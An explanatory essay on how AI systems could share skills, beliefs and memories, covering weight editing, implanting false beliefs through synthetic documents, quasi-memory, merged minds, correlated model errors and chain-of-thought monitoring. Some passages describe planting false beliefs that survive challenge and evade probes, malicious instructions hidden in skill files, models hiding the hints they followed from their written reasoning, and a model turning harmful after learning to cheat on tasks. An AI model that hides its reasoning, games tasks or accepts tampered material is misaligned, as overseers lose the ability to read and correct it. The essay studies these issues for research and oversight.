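Text remains useful between machines because it works across different models and people can edit it. A written skill can also include program code. Anthropic's PDF skill, for example, has a short program that lists all the fields in a form. The agent can run the program without reading its code or the PDF, and the result is the same whichever model runs it. In this respect, the program is closer than an adapter to Kurzweil's idea of downloading a skill, because it works immediately and exactly for any agent whose computer can run it.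 But like Bostrom's arithmetic module, it suits only jobs that someone can specify precisely.

People can also inspect a written skill before they install it, which matters because a skill can include instructions to leak data or misuse an agent's tools. Anthropic advises users to treat a skill like new software and check every file in the folder. A careful reader might notice a suspicious instruction or piece of code, but nobody can check the numbers in an adapter by reading them.

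Written instructions work less well for skills that depend on judgement. In a small test, Ma and colleagues improved an agent's skills once and reran three tasks. The agent's success rate at saving a report rose from 28.3% to 100%, because it had lacked only details such as where to put the file. Its success rate at working out deadlines rose only from 41.1% to 48.0%, which the team attributes to the subtler reasoning that task requires.

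A page is also too short to hold a large skill. At 1 bit per character, 4.8 kilobytes of text contain about 4,800 bits, far less than even a rank-1 adapter can store. Like a small adapter, the page about French contracts relies on what the model already knows. A long grammar guide could teach a model some French, but it would leave out most of a fluent speaker's tacit knowledge.

The same limit applies to physical skills, although written instructions can help with parts of them. *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026) gave written skills to models that control robots. For both models tested, a skill developed on one task saved time on another, but whether it made success on the first attempt more likely depended on the model. Written instructions can list the steps for putting a cup in a drawer, but the robot needs some other way to make the small adjustments that keep the cup from slipping.

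## Whether a copied memory or belief means the same to its receiver

Suppose one model sends another the note "Deliver by 03/04", and every character arrives intact. The sender learned to write dates from French contracts, so by "03/04" it means 3 April. The receiver learned from American contracts, so it arranges delivery for 4 March.

A shared date format would fix this, and both models would then aim for 3 April. But the sender chose that date because a new import duty takes effect on 4 April. If the goods run a day late, the sender will recalculate the price, while the receiver will only apologise for the delay. As long as the goods arrive on time, nobody could tell from the models' behaviour that the date means more to the sender.

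High fidelity can therefore mean that the bits are the same, that the receiver behaves as the sender would, or that the content plays the same part in the receiver's thinking as in the sender's. Copying a file guarantees only identical bits. For the receiver to behave as the sender would, it must also decode those bits as the sender does, so the private codes in models' weights are an obstacle. For the content to play the same part, the receiver also needs the other beliefs it connects to, such as the one about the import duty.

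### Why a belief is hard to insert alone

In *Brain Writing and Mind Reading* (1975), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that nobody could insert a single belief into a brain by writing it there like a sentence. He retells the argument in a short talk, *How Does the Brain Store Beliefs?*, with a story about a surgeon who works out how the brain stores beliefs. The surgeon adds "I have an older brother living in Cleveland" to the brain of a patient who has no brother. When the patient wakes up, someone asks whether he has any siblings, and he mentions the brother. They then ask for the brother's name, which the inserted sentence doesn't give.

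Asked about his older brother in Cleveland, the patient might make up an answer, such as that the brother is called Alfonso, drives a taxi and has two children. In that case the surgeon has installed something that produces a whole set of beliefs. Or the patient might stop and wonder why he said that, since he has no brother. The supposed belief then disappears as soon as he thinks about it. He might also go on repeating that he is an only child and has an older brother in Cleveland. Dennett thinks we would call this a fixation on a sentence rather than a belief. He concludes that beliefs come in systems, a view called holism.

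The philosopher Stephen Stich describes Mrs. T, a real woman who had worked for his family, in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, a chapter of his 1983 book. The assassination of President McKinley shocked her when she was young. In old age she gradually lost her memory. Shortly before her death she could still answer that McKinley was assassinated, but she didn't know what an assassination was, whether McKinley was alive or what dying meant. Almost everyone Stich asked said she no longer believed McKinley had been assassinated.

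Stich also imagines that one sentence from a far more advanced physics gets into the head of someone alive today. If the rest of that physics were there too, the sentence would interact with it exactly as it does in a future scientist's head. Because the rest is missing, Stich thinks the sentence hardly counts as a belief. Copying a file between unlike minds could have the same result.

However, people do accept new beliefs when they know little else about the subject. A man who learns from a lawyer's letter that he has a half-brother in Cleveland can believe it without knowing the brother's name. If asked, he can say he only found out this morning. He copes better than Dennett's patient because he knows where the belief came from and why he had never heard of the brother. The surgeon might therefore succeed by implanting a short explanation with the belief, without inventing a whole life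 for the brother.

The argument is also much weaker for near-identical copies. If two copies of a model separated an hour ago and one has since found that clause 14 of a contract conflicts with clause 22, the other already knows the same law and understands what a conflict is in the same way. The sender therefore needs to supply little beyond the finding itself.

### What happened when researchers edited single facts

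Researchers have tried something close to Dennett's surgery on language models. A method called ROME finds a layer that appears to hold a fact and changes that layer's weights so that the model gives a different answer. If the edit changes the model's answer about who is British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, its answer about who is married to the prime minister should change too.

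Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, tested whether edits spread in this way. They wrote questions that require a chain of two to four facts, and used only chains whose separate facts the model GPT-J already knew. They then edited up to four facts in each chain:

| Editing method | Edited facts recalled | Chain questions answered correctly | The same, with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
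| None | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT, a later version of ROME | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

The edited models mostly repeated the new fact without using it, much like Dennett's patient with his fixed sentence. GPT-J scored only 40.5% at combining facts before editing, and editing made it far worse. The team got better results by storing the edits as text instead of changing the weights. Their system splits a question into steps and checks each tentative answer against the stored edits.

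Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, ran a more controlled test. They built an artificial world in which some facts make others more likely. For example, where a person studied affects which job they probably have. They trained a model with 83 million weights on sentences about this world, then used a rank-1 adapter to change single facts in the model. Because they had built the world, they could calculate the probabilities the model should assign to related facts after each change.

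The model learned every edited fact, but when an edit should have changed its answer to a related question, it gave the right answer only 1% of the time. In one case, changing which university a woman attended should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not give the new answer. The model was tiny, and its probabilities were inconsistent even before the edits, so a larger one might do better.

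Hase's team also notes that an edit may not determine what else should change. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian or both from somewhere else. A receiver given only that one sentence has to guess which other beliefs to change. The question about the brother's name exposes the same gap.

### Implanting a belief along with its surroundings

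Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave models much more information about each false fact. They started with several paragraphs describing a world in which the fact is true, including background and consequences. One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the normal temperature is 350°F. A language model expanded each description into 40,000 documents, including news articles, academic papers and textbooks. The team mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and used them to train a LoRA adapter for a Llama model with 70 billion weights.

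They compared this with implanting the belief through the most effective of 20 persuasive prompts and through AlphaEdit, a more recent method of editing weights directly. They tried 24 false facts in four groups: invented events set after the model's training data ends, invented events set before then, plausible-sounding technical errors, and claims that contradict basic science or history.

The researchers tested whether the models used a belief by setting tasks that depended on it without mentioning it. For the cake example, they asked for code to run a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery and an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Models that had the belief in their prompt or had trained on the documents usually relied on it, except when the claim was absurd, while directly edited models mostly did not.

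To challenge the beliefs, the researchers then told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also had a second model argue against the belief for four turns. The prompted models often gave up the belief. Those trained on documents usually kept it, and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent by citing details from the invented background. Longer reasoning made almost no difference in a test of six facts on another model, Qwen3-32B.

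The results were less consistent for claims that contradict basic science. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems. But when asked to find the errors in a text that contained the law, it correctly identified the law as false. A belief can therefore guide a mind in some situations but not others, so a single test of behaviour is weak evidence that a copied belief affects behaviour wherever it is relevant.

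Slocum's team also looked for signs of belief in the models' activations by training a probe, a simple classifier, to separate true statements from false ones. The probe classed most implanted claims as true, whether they came from a prompt or from documents. In a stricter test on a smaller model, the team trained probes specifically to recognise implanted falsehoods. These probes detected most of them, but missed all the invented events dated after the training data and three of the five dated before it. Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieved a claim, because the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have detected that difference instead.

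Dennett was right that a belief needs others to support it, but it can still be transferred. The documents supplied the supporting beliefs, and the result was an ordinary adapter file. Any other copy of the same Llama model could load it and start recommending 450°F.

Most things that one copy would want to teach another are also easier to absorb than a false law of gravity, because they fit what the receiver already knows. The invented recent events in these experiments are the most similar to such material, and they were the hardest for the probes to detect. But they were an easy test, because the real events were surprising and the model often found the false version more plausible before any training.

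Later results are more mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports early experiments in which models trained on such documents reliably stated the new belief when asked but often did not act on it in other tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that training on synthetic documents did not stop a model from becoming more broadly harmful after it learned to cheat on its tasks.

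*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to get the same depth from text by training a model to treat any facts listed in its prompt as true. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the model still stopped treating them as true when someone argued with it over several turns.

Giving up a belief when challenged can be an advantage if the belief is wrong. If the sender was wrong about cakes, a receiver that read the claim in a note may drop it when a baker objects. A receiver that loaded the adapter may argue back, because the adapter reproduces the sender's confidence more faithfully than the note does, even when the sender is mistaken.

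### Remembering what someone else did

A belief about baking is equally true whoever holds it, but the truth of a memory of baking a cake depends on who has it, because the memory implies that whoever remembers it was in the kitchen.

In *Persons and Their Pasts* (1970), the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker introduced quasi-memory, which is like memory except that the remembered experience need not be one's own. He was responding to an old objection to John Locke's view that memory makes someone the same person over time. The objection is that people can remember only their own experiences, so the idea of memory already assumes that we know who is the same person as whom.

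In Derek Parfit's version of the definition, someone has an accurate quasi-memory of an experience if:

1. she seems to remember having it;
2. somebody did have it;
3. her apparent memory depends on that experience in the right kind of way.

The somebody can be anyone. Ordinary memories are the quasi-memories that people have of their own experiences.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines Jane, who agrees to have surgeons copy some of Paul's memories into her brain. She wakes up seeming to remember a marble-paved square, the cries of gulls and a white church across the water. The scene is Venice, which Paul has visited and Jane has not. If she knows about the operation, she can treat the scene as very detailed testimony about how Venice looked to Paul. She shouldn't conclude that she went there herself or dismiss the scene as a delusion.

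A digital mind that received a memory of checking a contract could reason in the same way. If the sender is reliable, it would have good reason to believe that clause 14 conflicts with clause 22, but it should not believe that it did the checking.

A receiver that mistakes a copied memory for its own work can become too confident. Suppose a check for a conflict gives the right answer 90% of the time, and a conflict was as likely as not beforehand. If the sender's check finds a conflict, the odds that there is one become 9 to 1, or 90%. If the receiver counts the copied memory as its own check and then also counts the sender's report, it will multiply 9 by 9 and get odds of 81 to 1, or almost 99%. The right figure is still 90%, because only one check took place.

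Labeling a memory or belief with its source would prevent this mistake. A shared note can begin with the sender's name and the date, which the receiver can read every time it uses the note, but weights have no obvious place for a label. Hase and colleagues complain that the standard tests of model editing give only the new fact, with no source, although people rely on the source to decide whether to believe a claim. A developer could mention the source throughout the training documents, but the model might later recall the fact without it, as people do when they remember a story but forget who told it.

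Labels are also useful only if the receiver takes them into account. Hase's team cites evidence that models sometimes learn more from sources that proved informative during fine-tuning, but that they often judge retrieved documents by poor signs of trustworthiness.

In 1990, the philosopher Marya Schechtman argued that much of what a memory contains depends on the rest of the person's life. Suppose Paul remembers having lunch in Venice with his sister, soon after they ended a long quarrel. If Jane receives only the sights and sounds, she will seem to remember eating with a stranger, and most of what mattered to Paul will be missing. If she also receives his relief and affection, she will feel close to a woman she has never met. A label identifying the woman as Paul's sister can't give Jane his memories of their childhood or the quarrel.

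Schechtman's objection matters less for memories that have little to do with their owner's life, such as what a church looks like or which clauses conflict. It also matters less when the memory passes between copies of the same person. If two copies of an uploaded Paul separated last week and one has since had lunch with his sister, the other knows her just as well, so the memory of the lunch will mean nearly the same to him. His one clear mistake would be thinking he was there, and a label can correct that.

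Copies of a mind have another reason to put dates and places on the memories they share. If one copy was in Venice at noon on Tuesday and the other was in Rome, each will seem to remember being in both cities at once after they swap memories. Copies also become less alike as they learn different things, so the memories they swap will gradually mean less to the copy that receives them.

### When two minds become one

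If two minds shared all their memories, it might stop making sense to ask whose memory was whose. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) describes several degrees to which minds could join. A teacher and student might have a light link through which knowledge passes gradually. One mind could take in another's memories but keep its own way of thinking. At the extreme, two minds would merge completely.

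To show why anyone would want this, they give the example of an economist who joins minds with a physicist. An idea in economics may resemble one in physics in a way that only someone who knows both fields deeply would notice. The two could explain their fields to each other, but they would first have to suspect that it was worth the time. In a joined mind, the physics would already be part of the economist's thinking. Copied knowledge would have to be integrated in the same way to have its full effect, which requires much more than giving the economist a file of physics facts to look up.

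Sotala and Valpola start from patients whose brains surgeons have divided to work out when two minds become one. Between 200 and 250 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a brain. Sotala and Valpola follow the view that cutting these fibres creates two conscious minds, each with its own knowledge and attention. Connecting two people's brains with enough fibres, probably at least millions, should then merge two minds into one.

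They base this on their view of how attention works. Each area of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, can often interpret what it receives in several ways, and signals from other areas help determine which interpretation it settles on. Most of the cortex therefore settles on the same object at any moment. If the links between two brains were strong enough for each to influence the other in this way, both would settle on the same object, and there would be one stream of attention. On this view, whether two minds are one depends on how strongly they influence each other from moment to moment, not on how much knowledge they share.

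Cutting the fibres between the brain's two hemispheres may not create two minds. In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two patients in whom these fibres had been cut and found that they could report where objects appeared anywhere in their field of view, whether they answered aloud or with either hand. The researchers concluded that the patients' perception was divided but their consciousness was not. If they are right, it is less clear that adding fibres would turn two minds into one.

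Sotala and Valpola also think that several streams of attention could share a single memory, if people had an artificial extension of the cortex that kept the streams from interfering. Chatbots already have a limited version of this, since thousands of separate conversations can run on the same weights. Whether that makes one mind or thousands depends on whether we count long-term memories or separate trains of thought.

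Merging also causes trouble for theories on which a person survives wherever their memories and character continue. Suppose Albert and Bob merge into Albob, who remembers both lives. On these theories, Albob is both Albert and Bob, which would make Albert and Bob the same person, yet they were two different people. Some philosophers avoid the contradiction by saying that Albob is someone new and that Albert and Bob no longer exist. Parfit answered puzzles like this by arguing that identity matters less than people think. In his view, what matters to Albert is how much of his mental life continues, which can be a matter of degree.

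Two minds might share all their memories and still have different goals. Sotala and Valpola imagine two minds that join to promote communism, study it further, and discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. The two minds may then want to separate. Sotala and Valpola suggest that, at the extreme, minds might share almost all their knowledge and differ only in their ultimate goals.

Sotala and Valpola leave open whether minds could share memories without also passing on their values. Experiments on subliminal learning give some reason to doubt that they could, since models picked up preferences from another model with the same base by training on lists of numbers it had generated. The similarity that helps copies understand each other's memories may also make it harder for them to keep their goals separate.

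Joined minds might not always be able to separate again. Sotala and Valpola expect that cutting the link between two brains would restore two minds, each without access to the other's knowledge, but they ask whether there is a point after which separation would do serious damage. Digital minds could protect themselves by each saving a copy before joining. If the merger went badly, someone could restart Albert and Bob from those files, though neither would remember anything Albob had done.

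## What fast sharing would change for groups of AI systems

Sotala and Valpola wrote about minds that join in pairs or small groups. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, described what an entire company might do with similar abilities.

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), Patel imagines Google run by an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Copies of this AI could replace all 30,000 of the company's middle managers. They would review code, answer customers' questions and negotiate deals, while a central copy, "mega-Sundar", took in whatever the others learned. Patel is 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work.

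Part of the scenario requires only copying whole minds, the easiest kind of sharing. If one AI became an outstanding engineer, Google could run a million copies with its tacit knowledge intact, or duplicate a team that works well together. Combining what the copies later learn is much harder. Patel suggests that mega-Sundar could do this through written summaries, shared activations or direct edits to its weights, and he expects "perfect knowledge transfer". Current methods are far from that. Summaries leave things out, translated caches have beaten text by only a few percentage points in the better tests, and models with an edited fact usually fail to draw the right conclusions from it.

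### Learning once for every copy

Patel argues in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025) that current models fall short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do roughly any mental work people can, mainly because they can't learn on the job. He compares working with them to teaching the saxophone by letting each student make one attempt, then sending her away and giving written notes to the next student. No notes would let a beginner play well on the first try. But if models could learn from experience and combine what all their copies learned, one AI would in effect be learning every job in the world.

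A simple model shows how much this could be worth. Suppose management consulting has K = 10,000 useful lessons, and N agents work as consultants. Each spends s = 10% of its time learning and the rest working for clients. A lesson takes one day to learn, so in t = 100 days each agent learns st = 10 lessons.

Without sharing, each agent knows only its own 10 lessons. With free sharing, it knows everything that any of them has learned. If lessons come up at random, some agents will learn the same ones, and the expected number of different lessons is about

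L = K(1 − e^(−Nst/K))

| Agents | Lessons each knows without sharing | Lessons each knows with sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 952 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 6,321 |
| 10,000 | 10 | Almost 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 10,000 |

An agent working alone would need more than 270 years to learn what a thousand agents learn in 100 days. Sharing would also let ten thousand agents cut their learning time to 1%, leaving more time for clients, and still know 6,321 lessons each. But going from ten thousand agents to a million adds almost nothing, because another agent already knows nearly every lesson the extra agents learn.

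A manager could avoid the overlap by assigning each agent different lessons, so that a thousand agents would cover all 10,000. This works for planned study, but not for lessons that depend on which problems clients happen to bring.

Real jobs probably have some common lessons and many rare ones, so the gain from adding agents would shrink gradually. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel expects the first thousand consultants to learn a great deal and the next thousand less, and he doubts that the millionth would see anything very important that the other 999,999 had missed. He suspects the gains might follow a power law. For example, if the number of different lessons grew with the square root of the total time spent learning, a hundred times as many agents would learn only ten times as many lessons in the same time.

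Some lessons also take a fixed time, however many agents want them. Suppose a farming project needs 900 days of analysis, which agents can divide among themselves, and 100 days for a crop to grow. One agent would take 1,000 days, a thousand agents would take 100.9, and a million would still take just over 100. Sotala gives the general formula, Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of the work can be divided among n workers, the work goes faster by a factor of

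1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

Here f is 0.9, so the project can go at most ten times faster. Extra agents could still plant more fields and learn more from the same 100 days.

The model also includes no overhead for sharing. If each lesson were a note of 100 tokens, 6,321 lessons would take up about 630,000 tokens, more than three times a context window of 200,000, so an agent would have to search for the notes it needed. It could instead receive the lessons through its weights, but averaging the copies' weights would dilute anything that only one copy had learned.

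### How quickly this could happen

Patel thinks an AI that learned on the job "might functionally become a superintelligence quite rapidly", even without better algorithms. Agents in different jobs learn different things, so overlap between their lessons weakens this argument less than the consulting example suggests. With a thousand agents in each of a thousand such jobs, the group would learn about 6.3 million lessons. How much that helps any one agent depends on whether lessons from plumbing, say, are useful in consulting.

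People who follow AI closely disagree about when models will learn this way. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. In the comments on his essay at Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), one of the writers behind the forecast *AI 2027* gave even odds of this happening by the end of 2028. He expects AI to take over much of AI research first, so advances that seem due in 2032 would arrive years earlier. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports similar optimism at Anthropic, where researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

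Patel replies to the first argument that researchers have worked on the problem for decades, and that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn seems unlikely to solve it. In December 2025 he predicted that companies would release early versions soon but might need another 5 to 10 years to match people. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in the same comments that learning from few examples might take a lot of computing, which would also slow things down.

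The newsletter Interconnects disagrees with Patel about what is missing, and treats learning on the job as mostly a matter of giving models the right information at the right time. The tests of written skills partly support both views, because notes helped a lot when an agent lacked a procedure but much less when the task required judgement.

The main chatbots' weights are still fixed between versions, but *AI 2027* describes a gradual transition in which developers fine-tune a model on records of real work, first every week and later every day. Cursor already does something similar for one narrow skill by frequently updating its code-suggestion model.

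### When every copy makes the same mistake

Sharing spreads mistakes as efficiently as skills. Suppose an AI that checks contracts approves one bad clause in ten, so a company adds a second AI to check its work. If the second has the same error rate but makes its mistakes independently, only 1% of bad clauses will get past both. If the second is an exact copy that does the same check, the figure stays close to 10%.

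Most pairs of models fall between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the checkers' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The team tested 15 models from five families, using probes on each model's activations to detect whether it treated a claim as true. With one type of probe, the correlation averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. In the contract example, a checker from a different family would therefore reduce the share of bad clauses that both approve from 4.2% to 3.3%.

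The benefit in the team's own data was equally small. Shared mistakes fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with that probe, but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. A company would usually gain more from a more accurate second checker than from one made by a different developer.

Models built by different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

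People also tend to choose the same tempting wrong answers, so comparing AI systems' errors with people's is more informative than comparing them with random choice. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent opinions a panel of models provides. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number is

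k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

When nine AI judges from seven model families judged whether one sentence follows from another, their average correlation was 0.391, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Kohli reports the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes for human annotators on three sets of similar questions. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would almost never agree on a wrong answer.

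Shared errors can harm people outside the group. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked them independently at random. Some agreement between models is reasonable, because an unsuitable applicant should rank low everywhere, but an applicant whom the models misjudge has few other chances at an interview.

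It is less clear how alike models are when a question has no right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that different models' answers to open-ended requests were 71% to 82% similar on average, on a measure that compares meaning. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) replied that answers to the same request score highly on this measure even when they express different ideas. After the researchers allowed for this, the answers were still somewhat alike. When they asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. Changing the instructions reliably produced more variety. Neither team collected answers from people, so the studies don't show how much more varied those would be.

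### Why a group may need members that differ

Differences between members are useful only if the group can tell which member is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) asked 15 models multiple-choice legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time, so they often outvoted the ones that got it right.

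This helps explain why experiments on mixed teams have had conflicting results. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that two agents with different models and assigned personas outperformed 16 identical ones, while *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025) found that diversity often reduced accuracy. In *When Agents Disagree* (2026), a mixed team did much better than a team of identical agents when a judge selected the best answer, but had no advantage under majority voting. Mixed teams should therefore help most with work such as programming, where someone can test each answer.

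Even the models in a large and varied group can all fail on the same problems. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) gave 67 models from 21 providers the same 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 17. That is more than twice the number predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. The count is small, though, and an error in the answer key could also make every model appear to fail.

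Groups may also need variety to keep finding better methods. In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007), David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated agents that searched for solutions to a complex problem and copied better ones from their neighbours. Groups that spread information quickly improved sooner but ended up with worse solutions, because their members copied an early success and stopped trying alternatives.

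In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), Patel expects AI minds to become more diverse once they learn from different experiences. Pooling everything they learned would undo some of that diversity. A company could share facts and corrections immediately while letting some copies develop their own methods for longer.

Deliberate faults can spread in the same way. If someone tampers with a skill file, every agent that loads it is at risk. Patel asks how developers would stop users from planting malicious tendencies in a model that learns from all its users. Corrections can spread just as fast, but someone has to notice the fault first, and copies that share a blind spot may all miss it.

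### Messages that people can read

People can read what agents write to one another in text. If the agents exchange weights or caches, their supervisors see only numbers.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) argues for keeping models' reasoning readable. About 40 researchers wrote the position paper, and Hinton endorsed it. Models solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. A model can do only a limited number of calculations in sequence per token, so on a long enough problem it has to write down results and read them back. A person or a second model can read them too, and may notice a harmful plan before the first model carries it out.

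Korbak's team calls this opportunity fragile because further training could make the written steps harder to understand, and models that reason in activations might not write any. They recommend that developers measure how readable a model's reasoning is and consider this when deciding how to train and release models. The same concern applies to systems such as LatentMAS.

Readable text doesn't always show how a model reached its answer. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time. DeepSeek's R1 did so only 39% of the time. This weakens Korbak's argument without refuting it, because following a hint takes so little calculation that a model can do it without writing it down. A long, complicated plan would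 be harder to leave out of the text. The experiments on subliminal learning showed that text can also carry traits that no reader would notice.

People also have some ways to check activations. If a copy of a model sends the cache of a known text, a supervisor can have another copy read the text and compare the two caches. Probes can also detect some of the information in activations. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, pairs of probes accepted the same false claim 9% of the time, compared with 13% for the models' written answers. But a probe detects only what someone trained it to find, whereas a reader may notice something unexpected in a message.

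For now, companies would lose little accuracy by keeping messages in text, so they would be tempted to use caches more for speed than for accuracy. Patel suggests that tokens may help, because the sender has to work out what matters to fit a thought into a few symbols. He adds that these tokens need not resemble human language. If they don't, people might not be able to read them either.

### What companies will share

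The fastest ways to share also require the most trust. An adapter or a cache works best when shared between copies of the same base model, and a company that keeps its weights secret can't let a rival run a copy. Fast sharing may therefore be common within companies and rare between them.

Suppose a lesson costs $100,000 to learn and is worth $30,000 to each of ten rival firms. It is worth $300,000 to them together, but no firm will pay for it alone, and each would rather copy it after another firm has paid. Sotala calls this free riding and notes that copies of one mind could avoid it if they shared the same goals and had no self-interest. A company with ten divisions would also avoid it, because it would pay once and get the whole $300,000 benefit.

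Patel expects knowledge to become what mainly separates automated firms. If any company can copy excellent engineers, a firm's advantage has to come from data and experience that others lack. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, add that a group of copies might earn its living from the intellectual property it embodies, and could lose that property to a single act of digital piracy.

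A company that uses AI may also refuse to let the developer learn from its work. A law firm would not want a model to learn its negotiating position in one conversation and use it to help the other side in the next. Patel notes that after months of learning about a company, a model would be hard to replace, much like an experienced employee, so the developer could charge more. He expects developers to offer discounts to customers who allow training on their sessions, and perhaps to withhold their best models from those who refuse.

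Companies do share some knowledge as written skills. Text is well suited to this because the owner can choose exactly what to reveal.

Patel has given different forecasts of whether pooled experience would let one developer pull far ahead. In December 2025 he expected rivals to copy any breakthrough quickly, as they had before, perhaps by hiring one another's staff or working out how a new feature operates. In his 2026 essay he expects the leader's advantage to grow, because a better model attracts more users and then learns more from them. Both could happen, since a rival that copies the learning method still lacks the experience, and would need its own users or the leader's records or weights to get it.
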